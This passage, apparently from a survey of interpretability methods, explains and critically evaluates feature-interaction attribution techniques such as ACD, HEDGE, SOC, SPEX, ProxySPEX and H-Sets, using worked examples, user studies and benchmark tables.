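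The crosses in the review are largely justified for the proportional bias rule, which both the convolutional and the later transformer versions use, although the review does not prove them. How much they matter depends on the purpose of the attribution. There is good reason to insist on implementation invariance when explaining how a prediction depends on the input words, but not when identifying which attention heads produced it, because two networks can reach the same output through different components.

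The sign change in the table is hard to defend even for that second purpose, because the three networks differ only in where they add a constant. Relevance propagation leaves the bias as a separate remainder and gives 3 and −1 for all three. Contextual decomposition could do the same by keeping a third part for biases alongside β and γ, much as Jumelet and colleagues kept the intercepts separate inside the gates of an LSTM.

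## Building a hierarchy of phrases and image regions

Someone has to choose a group of words or image patches before it can be scored. Singh and colleagues' method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), automates this choice with a search that builds a tree of words or image patches.

### How ACD grows a phrase

The search works as follows:

1. Score every single word or patch and put them all in a priority queue, a list that keeps its highest-ranked item at the front.
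2. Take the top-ranked groups from the queue and add them to the tree. A cut-off parameter controls how many groups leave the queue at once.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word or pixel, in every possible way.
4. Put the extended groups in the queue, ranked by their gain, which is the score of the extended group minus the score of the original one.
5. Repeat until the search has selected every word. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one by one, using the same ranking.

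On ImageNet photographs, Singh and colleagues start from 14-by-14 superpixels (small blocks of pixels) to save computation. They also fill in any pixels that a growing patch surrounds.

Suppose a network gives these invented scores: −0.6 for "not", 0.2 for "very", 1.5 for "good", 2.4 for "very good" and −1.8 for "not very good". "Good" has the highest score among the single words, so it enters the tree first. Its only neighbour is "very", and adding it gives a gain of 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. This gain is higher than the scores of the two remaining words, so "very good" enters next. Extending it to the whole phrase gives a gain of −1.8 − 2.4 = −4.2, so the whole phrase enters last, after "very" and "not". The tree has the three words at the bottom, "very good" (2.4) in the middle and "not very good" (−1.8) at the top, so a reader can see that "not" reverses a strongly positive phrase.

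The gain subtracts the score of only one part from the score of the phrase. For "very good" it is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, which includes the 0.2 that "very" contributes by itself. The interaction that Murdoch and colleagues measured in their negation test subtracts the scores of both parts, which gives 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. The 2021 review by Singh and colleagues calls both quantities the "CD interaction score".

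The choice affects which groups a reader sees. If "funny" and "good" score 1.5 each and 3 together, they do not interact, but joining them brings a gain of 1.5 and ranks ahead of "very good". The gain also depends on which part the search extends. Extending "very" to "very good" brings a gain of 2.2, while extending "good" brings 0.9, but the interaction is 0.7 either way. Because the ranking uses signed values, the group with the strongest interaction in the example, −3.6 between "not" and "very good", comes last.

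### What the trees showed

Singh and colleagues used ACD to examine a negative film review that their LSTM classified as positive. The tree correctly scores "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score becomes wrongly positive only where the two phrases join. Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a positive interaction between them. The colours in the tree do not establish this, because phrases with scores of 3 and −2 would have a positive total without any interaction. The tree does show that the LSTM read each phrase correctly on its own, so the error arises when they are combined.

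In the image example, VGG-16 labels a photograph "puck". ACD finds separate patches on the puck and on a hockey player's skates. Only when these two patches merge does the score for "puck" stand out from the scores for the other leading classes. The network has apparently learned that skates are strong evidence for a puck. This association works in ImageNet, but it could cause errors where pucks appear without players. Singh and colleagues did not cover the skates and run the network again, which would have tested this interpretation directly.

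### Choosing the better of two models

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people judge a network. Eleven graduate students from their institution, all of whom had taken a class in machine learning, saw explanations from two versions of a model and had to pick the more accurate one. The weaker version was a copy with some of its weights randomly permuted:

| Dataset | Weights permuted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
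|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

Each question showed two inputs, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so students could not just choose the model that got the example right. Each student answered three questions for every combination of dataset and method, 36 in all. The methods were ACD, contextual decomposition without a tree, integrated gradients and occlusion.

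On film reviews, students chose better than chance only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition. ACD did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition. On MNIST, all methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, students beat chance only with ACD, but the p-values for its advantage over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15.

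The comparison with plain contextual decomposition isolates the effect of the tree, because both methods use the same kind of score. It gives no firm evidence that the tree helped people pick the better model on any of the three datasets. With eleven students and three questions per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The students also ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust a model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on film reviews and ImageNet (p < 0.005). Its average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 is best. On MNIST, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion only.

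The tree increased trust more clearly than it improved judgement, which is a reason for caution. All the trust questions used correct predictions from the accurate model, so the study cannot show whether ACD would have made people equally confident about wrong predictions.

### Stability under attack

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. Singh and colleagues applied five attacks to MNIST digits and checked whether the trees changed too. They ranked the pixels of each image by the order in which they joined the tree, then correlated the rankings before and after the attack. For comparison, they ran the same search with occlusion scores. Each figure is an average over 100 predictions:

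| Attack | ACD | Same search with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.590 | 0.131 |

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features of an image and ignore noise. The result is useful to anyone worried that tiny changes to an image will distort its explanation. Occlusion is clearly more vulnerable to such changes.

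However, a tree can be stable without being faithful. In the paper's illustration, the attack changes the network's answer from 0 to 6, but the tree for 0 stays much the same. The tree ignores the noise that caused the error, so it would tell a user little about why the network now predicts 6. The test measured only the order of the pixels, and the scores at the nodes may have changed more.

### Scoring a phrase apart from its sentence

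Jin and colleagues accept the tree but want its scores to be independent of context. The joint score of two phrases minus their separate scores measures what combining them adds only if neither separate score already reflects the other phrase. Singh and colleagues' newer rules do not solve this, because the share of each bias still depends on γ.

Jin and colleagues solve this by averaging over contexts. For each phrase, a language model trained on the same data generates replacements for the $N$ words around it. Their two methods then use these samples.

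Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) changes the rule for activation functions. If σ is the function, the new rule is

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

where γ now comes from the sampled contexts. Under the original averaging rule for tanh, a term of 1 received 0.482 next to −2 and 0.396 next to +2. If the sampled contexts contribute −2, 0 and 2, SCD gives the term 0.332 whichever of them the actual sentence contains.

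Sampling and occlusion (SOC) needs no access to the inside of the network. It places the phrase $p$ in each sampled context $c$, replaces the phrase with padding tokens, and averages the change in the model's score $s$ over $K$ samples:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\big[s(p, c) - s(\text{padding}, c)\big]$$

In the toy function for "not very good", ordinary occlusion gave "good" a score of −3. Suppose four sampled contexts produce "not very good", "very good" and two phrases in which neither "not" nor "very" comes before "good". The occlusion scores for "good" are then −3, 3, 2 and 2, and its SOC score is their average, 1.

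SOC requires many model runs. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and resampled ten neighbouring words, so each phrase takes 40 runs. A tree that merges 20 words two groups at a time has 39 nodes and would need 1,560 runs, compared with 39 passes for contextual decomposition. The scores also still depend partly on the sentence, because words outside the resampled region stay in place and influence the language model's samples.

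The following table adds BERT and more attribution methods to the earlier correlations with linear word coefficients and human phrase ratings on film reviews. GradSHAP is related to integrated gradients and scores a phrase by summing its word scores.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
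| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Averaging over contexts makes a large difference for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. GradSHAP matches SCD on BERT phrases even though it cannot represent interactions, so a high phrase correlation doesn't show that a method captures how words combine.

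The low ACD figures for the LSTM are puzzling, because Singh and colleagues had found that their new rules made little difference on such a network. The likely reason is a difference in implementation. Jin and colleagues describe ACD as applying $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ to activation functions in general, which for a sigmoid gate credits the phrase with ½ even when it contributes nothing. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues define the new rule for the ReLU and refer readers to the original rules for sigmoid and tanh. If the implementations did differ in this way, the ACD row tests a version of the method that Singh and colleagues did not use on LSTMs.

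Jin and colleagues also built a case where scoring the phrase alone fails. They trained an LSTM on the usual reviews and on isolated words with reversed labels. The network classified whole reviews as accurately as before, but the correlations for the phrase-alone baseline fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. The baseline correctly measures how this network treats an isolated word, but a user usually wants to know how it treats that word in a review. Sampling realistic contexts keeps the network closer to the inputs it was trained to handle.

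In a trust study modelled on that of Singh and colleagues, people ranked SOC above both ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001) for a BERT model of film reviews. The phrases came from the dataset's grammatical trees, so this study did not test the search for groups. Jin and colleagues used the ACD search for an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations. With this search, SCD identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as evidence that two people are siblings, which plain contextual decomposition missed. Participants also ranked SCD clearly above plain contextual decomposition and the phrase-alone baseline on this task.

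### HEDGE splits from the top down

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build the hierarchy from the top down instead of from the bottom up. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the interaction between the parts is weakest. It then compares every possible cut in all the remaining pieces, makes the one with the weakest interaction, and repeats this until only single words are left, which takes $n-1$ cuts for a text of $n$ words.

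HEDGE measures the interaction between two parts of a text with the Shapley interaction index, treating pieces of text as the players and replacing absent pieces with padding. To limit model runs, it varies only the two parts and a few neighbouring pieces. Two neighbouring pieces give four contexts. The contexts with both neighbours present or both absent get a weight of ⅓ each, and the other two get ⅙ each.

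A separate formula scores each piece for display:

$$\psi(p) = f_{\hat y}(p) - \max_{y' \neq \hat y} f_{y'}(p)$$

Here $f_{\hat y}(p)$ is the model's output, given only the piece $p$, for the class it predicted from the full text, and the second term is the highest output for any other class. This is a version of scoring the phrase alone, so it should also give misleading scores for the LSTM with reversed word labels.

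Top-down search has an advantage when several words matter only together. For example, a model might output 1 for a four-word text if the first three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Those three words score 0 individually and in pairs, so ACD finds no gain until it adds the third word, and it may stop before then. HEDGE compares the three possible cuts. The interaction is 1 across the two cuts that divide the trio and 0 across the cut that separates the fourth word, so HEDGE cuts there and keeps the trio together.

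The two searches can also produce different trees for the same model. In the earlier example, suppose "not very" scores −0.5. The prediction is negative, so HEDGE uses the outputs for the negative class, which here are the same scores with their signs reversed. The interaction across a cut after "not" is 1.8 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.6, and across a cut before "good" it is 1.8 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.8. HEDGE cuts before "good" because the interaction is weaker there, which keeps "not very" as a phrase, while ACD groups "very good".

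HEDGE also picks the lowest signed interaction, which is not always the one closest to zero. "Bad" and "awful" overlap in their effect, which gives them an interaction of −1 for the negative class. HEDGE would therefore separate them before separating two words that do not interact.

### The evidence for HEDGE

Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words that each method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For an LSTM on film reviews, it fell by 0.458 with HEDGE, 0.441 with leave-one-out and 0.384 with contextual decomposition. HEDGE also caused the largest drop on a second dataset of longer reviews and for the two other model types, a convolutional network and BERT. These figures cover only the single words at the bottom of the tree. Leave-one-out did better when fewer words were deleted.

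A second test compared whole phrases. Chen and colleagues took the top-scoring phrase, scattered its words at random through the rest of the text, and averaged the fall in probability over 100 repetitions. On the LSTM, the fall was 0.020 for HEDGE and 0.015 for ACD on the short reviews, and 0.050 and 0.038 on the longer ones. However, scattering a longer phrase disrupts the text more, and the test did not control for phrase length.

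Nine crowd workers then tried to guess the model's prediction for 100 film reviews. They saw each review along with the top-scoring feature from each method, limited to five words. Their guesses matched the LSTM's prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's result is consistent with its scoring formula, which picks the phrase that the model most confidently assigns to the predicted class. The experiment is not evidence that hierarchies help people, because the workers never saw a tree and LIME came close with single words.

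With BERT, the match fell to 75%, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possibility is that BERT relies more on context, which would make a five-word phrase less informative about its prediction. Their scattering test gives some support for this, since the probability fell by at least 0.10 for BERT on both datasets.

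The trees appear only in selected examples. In one, BERT correctly classifies a positive review and its tree keeps "not a bad" together, while the LSTM misclassifies the review and its tree shows "bad" lowering the score. The hierarchy is useful here because it identifies the phrase that the two models treat differently. In another example, Chen and colleagues fault ACD for giving "bravura" and "emptiness" the wrong polarities. But the LSTM had misclassified that review, so the ordinary meaning of the words is a poor guide to how the network treated them.

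Chen and colleagues also ran their own search from the bottom up and found that it worked worse. In "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down version isolated "waste of good" earlier. They explain that the first merges involve many small pieces, so the interaction estimates contain larger errors, and later merges build on those errors.

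### What both searches can miss

ACD and HEDGE build their trees greedily, taking the best next step and never reconsidering it. If HEDGE separates two words early, it cannot rejoin them, even if a later calculation would show that they belong together. A tree is therefore one reasonable way to organise the input, and another search on the same scores may produce a different one.

Both methods also group only neighbouring words, and ACD likewise groups only neighbouring pixels. They cannot show "neither" and "nor" as a group without including everything between them, even though attention heads in a transformer can connect distant words directly. A 2023 method by Ju and colleagues removes this restriction, but *PE* (2024) describes its search as slow. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that both Ju and colleagues' method and HEDGE struggle with long texts.

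### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies have tested other kinds of hierarchy. In one by Boyle and colleagues, ten participants used a tool to divide texts into meaningful segments of their own choosing and obtain Shapley values for them. In one example, GPT-4o mini declines to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences point to the right part of the text, but smaller segments such as "signature and only dish" show more precisely what the model used. The smaller segments also raise a fidelity score based on adding and removing text from 0.77 to 0.96.

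Four experts then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods and judged which best informed them about the model's reasoning. They chose the human groupings in 64% of comparisons, MExGen in 28%, and PartitionSHAP in 8%. MExGen starts with large units and refines only the most important ones, while PartitionSHAP computes Shapley-style scores over a tree of text spans. Boyle and colleagues attribute the difference partly to automatic groupings that cut across natural phrases. The percentages are rough because there were only four judges, but they suggest that a computed tree may not contain the groups a reader would find useful.

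A larger study concerns images. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, divide a photograph into nested shapes based on its light and dark areas and give each shape a Shapley value. Forty-three participants saw images masked according to different explanations and had to name the object. They also chose the explanation they found easiest to interpret:

| Method | Correct guesses | Share of preferences |
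|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | – |

Grad-CAM produces an ordinary heat map with no hierarchy, while the other three methods use nested regions. People made the most correct guesses with Grad-CAM but liked it least, so preference is a poor substitute for measuring what an explanation helps people do. The guessing task also has a weakness, because a mask that leaves the whole object visible makes guessing easy even if the network relied on the background.

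*HiBRIDGE* (2026) reports a similar split for a robot that takes part in group conversations. Its hierarchical explanations come from a Bayesian network, so they are only loosely related to trees of words. When participants saw hierarchical and flat explanations side by side, they chose the hierarchical ones significantly more often (p = 0.014). The average ratings, 4.28 and 4.18, did not differ significantly, and neither kind of explanation helped people predict what the robot would do next.

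*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed, and notes that researchers rely far more on computed metrics than on user studies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that few tests have domain experts use attributions for real tasks, although such tests are often the most relevant to practical decisions.

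## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, so nobody can run a model on all of them. Even small groups are too numerous in a long text, since 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 inputs. Contextual decomposition scores a group in one pass, but it needs the network's activations, and companies that sell access to a closed model usually provide only its outputs. The remaining option is to hide some inputs and see how the output changes, as Archipelago does for one pair at a time. SPEX tests tens of thousands of combinations of hidden inputs and uses the results to find the large interactions. ProxySPEX is designed to do the same with fewer combinations.

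### A model as a function of what is masked

Take one text and treat the model's output as a function $f(S)$ of the set $S$ of words left unmasked. Any such function has an exact Fourier representation:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S \cap T|}F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S \cap T|}f(S)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ corresponds to a set of words $T$. It is added to the sum if an even number of those words are present and subtracted if the number is odd.

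In the earlier "not good" example, the output was 0 with both words masked, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for both. The coefficients are:

| Set | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0 − 0.5 + 2 − 1.5) / 4 | 0 |
| "not" | (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5) / 4 | 1 |
| "good" | (0 − 0.5 − 2 + 1.5) / 4 | −0.25 |
| "not" and "good" | (0 + 0.5 − 2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.75 |

They reproduce the four outputs. With neither word present, all signs are plus and the sum is 0 + 1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 0. With "not" alone, it is 0 − 1 − 0.25 + 0.75 = −0.5. With "good" alone, it is 0 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2. With both words, it is 0 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1.5.

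The coefficients are hard to read directly, because a positive coefficient for a single word means the word lowers the output on average. Multiplying $F(T)$ by $(-2)^{|T|}$ fixes this and gives −2 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and −3 for the pair, which are the Shapley values and the interaction from before. In longer texts, the same multiplication gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is a group's interaction averaged over all contexts with equal weight.

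Möbius coefficients also describe the function exactly, but Kang and colleagues found that they amplify noise. The Möbius coefficient of a five-word set adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small errors can accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all outputs, so small errors in the outputs remain small.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets of inputs. Under this assumption, finding them resembles decoding a message from a noisy channel, and SPEX uses tools from error-correcting codes to do it.

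It starts by drawing eight random groups of words. Each of the 256 possible combinations of these groups defines a mask, in which a word is present if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen groups. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 numbers, called bins. For a 100-word text, each bin is the sum of $2^{92}$ coefficients of the full function. If only a hundred or so coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one of them.

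SPEX then finds which set of words that coefficient belongs to by flipping the same words in all 256 masks, hiding those that were present and restoring those that were hidden. Each coefficient stays in its bin, but its sign reverses if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words, so the pattern of signs across different flips identifies the set. Suppose a bin holds the −0.75 for "not" and "good", plus some small remnants. Flipping either word alone changes the value to roughly +0.75, while flipping both, or flipping an unrelated word, leaves it near −0.75.

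Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds for a 1,000-word text. SPEX chooses the flips with a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, which cuts the number of rounds to about 50 and tolerates some wrong signs. The main experiments allow for five errors, and each word in the set uses up one of them. Basic decoding is therefore guaranteed to recover a three-word set with up to two wrong signs, but a five-word set only if every sign is right.

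Two large coefficients sometimes fall into the same bin. To separate them, SPEX runs the procedure on three independent draws of the random groups. After decoding a coefficient in one draw, SPEX subtracts it from the bins in the others, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. This continues until SPEX finds no more large coefficients. A text of 467 to 973 words needs 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls, counting the unflipped round.

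### Results for reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text datasets. For film reviews, they used DistilBERT, a small BERT-type classifier, and the output was the positive logit. The other two datasets were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. For these, the output was the likelihood that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would give its original answer after inputs were masked. The inputs were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets.

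They measured faithfulness as $R^2$ on 10,000 new random masks per text. A score of 1 means the recovered coefficients predict every output, and 0 means they do no better than always predicting the average output.

| Data and input length | SPEX | Best method without interactions | Best method that lists all small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
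| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but by varying amounts. The gain is only 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. Listing all small groups does about as well as SPEX where it is feasible, so the main benefit of SPEX is that it still works on longer inputs. The perfect score for the shortest reviews means little, because SPEX made at least 16,128 calls per review and an 11-word review has only 2,048 subsets.

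In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's interactions overlapped with these sentences more than those of two rival indices did. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the annotations are a flat list, so agreement with them shows that SPEX found the right sentences but not that it correctly described how the model combines them.

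Some of the case studies also change the input. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the altered trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. The prompt ends by saying that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This is a reason not to pull it, so it should help the model answer correctly, but SPEX gave many words in that sentence negative scores, and deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. GPT-4o mini failed about as often, but different words caused its errors. For that closed model, Kang and colleagues used the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", so even a black-box method needs some numerical output.

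SPEX also works on images. When a vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found positive interactions between the patches showing the dog and those showing the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. The negative interactions indicate redundancy, since one part is nearly enough to recognise the dog.

### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by using a pattern in the coefficients that SPEX finds. They took 20 samples each from a film review task and an image captioning task and ran SPEX until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. For each large coefficient, they checked whether the sets with one member removed also had large coefficients. On average, more than 80% did, a structure they call hierarchical.

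Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation. In the earlier function that needs all three of its inputs, no pair has an effect by itself, yet all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size, ⅛. The hierarchy therefore does not show that a three-word interaction comes with separate effects for pairs of those words. This makes no difference to the search, because the coefficients of the smaller sets lead it to the larger set either way.

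ProxySPEX masks words at random, keeping each with probability one half, and runs the model on the masked inputs. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree that has split on "good" can then split on "not" within one of the branches, extending the single word to a pair.

A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from its splits. At each split, the average of the two branches gives the coefficients without the splitting word, and half their difference (word absent minus word present) gives those with it. Suppose a tree splits on "good" and then on "not". Without "good", the outputs are 0 without "not" and −0.5 with it, so their average is −0.25 and half their difference is 0.25. With "good", the outputs are 2 and −1.5, which give 0.25 and 1.75. Combining the branches in the same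 way gives 0 for the empty set, −0.25 for "good", (0.25 + 1.75)/2 = 1 for "not" and (0.25 − 1.75)/2 = −0.75 for the pair, as before. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the fit of the full set in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this.

The tests of ProxySPEX used 20 film reviews and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned photographs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. The number of model calls ranged from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$, which for 100 inputs is about 1,300 to 5,300. Averaged across the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero and does not model interactions. On film reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, but total time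 fell by less, to about a third for reviews and a fifth for captions. It is unclear which Llama model answered the questions, because the paper's main text names two 8-billion-parameter versions and the appendix names a 3-billion-parameter one.

A second test removed the inputs that each method ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output more than removing LASSO's on all four datasets. With the same number of calls, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

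### Training images and attention heads

The inputs can also be training examples or parts of a network. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Masking a photograph here means training a new network without it. They used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images, and looked for pairs and triples of photographs that affected the prediction for a test image. ProxySPEX found redundant groups, often near-duplicates, and complementary groups, which helped more together than separately. The evidence consists of selected pictures, and the sorting is imperfect. For one test image of a frog, the photographs it classed as complementary were redundant pictures of birds.

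In the experiment with attention heads, Butler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. They took three neighbouring layers with 96 heads in total, switched off random subsets of heads 5,000 times, and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets, though with so few questions, one answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point. Interactions between heads, especially within the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted function in later layers.

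The later paper *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that simpler tasks do not require interactions. It looks for the attention heads that a Llama model needs for school mathematics problems, using a method that estimates only each head's individual effect. After 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, switching off the method's top five heads hurt accuracy about as much as switching off the five that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations. ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads and had a tenth of its original budget, so this was not a fair test of the two methods at full strength. Still, the result is a reason to try a linear method first when the aim is only to find a few important components.

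### H-Sets

An image has too many combinations of pixels to mask each one, but if the network's weights are available, one can use derivatives instead. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) computes second derivatives of the class logit to look for pixels whose effects depend on each other. As with Integrated Hessians, the ReLUs first have to be smoothed.

The search first divides the photograph into regions with the Segment Anything Model. Within a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score and adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds 0.5. It repeats this step from the newly added pixels until the set reaches a limit of 2,000 or 3,000 pixels, then moves to another region, and stops when it has five sets. Because the search uses only positive second derivatives, it would miss negative interactions, such as the −3 between "not"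 and "good" or redundancy between parts of an object.

H-Sets scores a set of pixels by drawing random subsets of it. For each subset, it measures how steeply the logit changes in the direction of those pixels and averages the absolute value along the path from a baseline to the image. It then adds up the results. The formula does not subtract the effects of smaller subsets, although Mehrotra and colleagues describe it as a way of isolating interactions. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the two single inputs get 1 each and the pair gets 1.41. The sum is 3.41, although the inputs do not interact and the output rises by only 2. This example also contradicts the paper's claim that the scores never add up to more than the change in output. It is safer to read the scores as the importance of a region.

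Mehrotra and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and measuring how far accuracy fell. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and from CUB, a set of bird photographs. MoXI is an earlier method that inserts and deletes image patches. The last column shows H-Sets when the search starts from random pixels:

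| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
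| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets has the highest score in every row, but on the bird photographs its lead over integrated gradients is at most 0.05. With random starting pixels, it scores lower than integrated gradients on three of the four bird networks. Much of its success on the bird photographs evidently comes from starting from pixels where integrated gradients is high. Changing the threshold for second derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected the result on ImageNet, so it is hard to tell how much the interactions contribute. H-Sets also takes 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients.

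### What masking can distort

SPEX and ProxySPEX replace masked words with a token for unknown words. Their random masks hide about half the text, almost always leaving between 35 and 65 words of a 100-word review. DistilBERT was trained on intact text and may respond differently to such fragments than to a complete review. The $R^2$ scores do not reveal this problem, because the test masks are the same kind as those used for fitting. An explanation can predict the outputs for fragments well and still be wrong about how small changes to the full text affect the output, which is usually what a user wants to know.

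Removing a few influential inputs from the full text is a more relevant check, and both methods did well on it in many of the comparisons. Editing the trolley prompt is better still, because the result is ordinary text. For images, Mehrotra and colleagues filled in the removed pixels because plain deletion creates artefacts absent from the network's training data. For text, one could similarly replace words with plausible alternatives, as the sampling and occlusion method does, but each score would then also depend on the replacements.

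The sparsity assumption can also fail. If many coefficients are large, most bins in SPEX contain several of them and the decoding fails. A model whose answer depends on whether most of several hundred words are positive would be a bad case, since part of its output would be spread over a vast number of tiny coefficients. On DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variation unexplained, and it is unclear from the scores whether the missing part is many small interactions or a few that SPEX failed to decode. ProxySPEX's boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, because no single split was useful on its own.

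Even a perfect fit would describe only how the output depends on the inputs. Two networks that always give the same outputs have the same Fourier coefficients, even if they work differently inside, and the trees in ProxySPEX need not resemble anything in the model. Butler and colleagues therefore present the method as a complement to research on internal mechanisms. It can show that an answer depends on three particular sentences together, but not which layers combine them.

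Long lists of interactions are also hard for people to use. Sanchez and Yu, the latter a co-author of SPEX, grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence and give SPEX "Partial" on three and "Unaddressed" on two. The two unaddressed levels are whether different users would understand its output in the same way and whether its findings have led to predictions that new experiments confirmed.

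## Penalizing explanations during training

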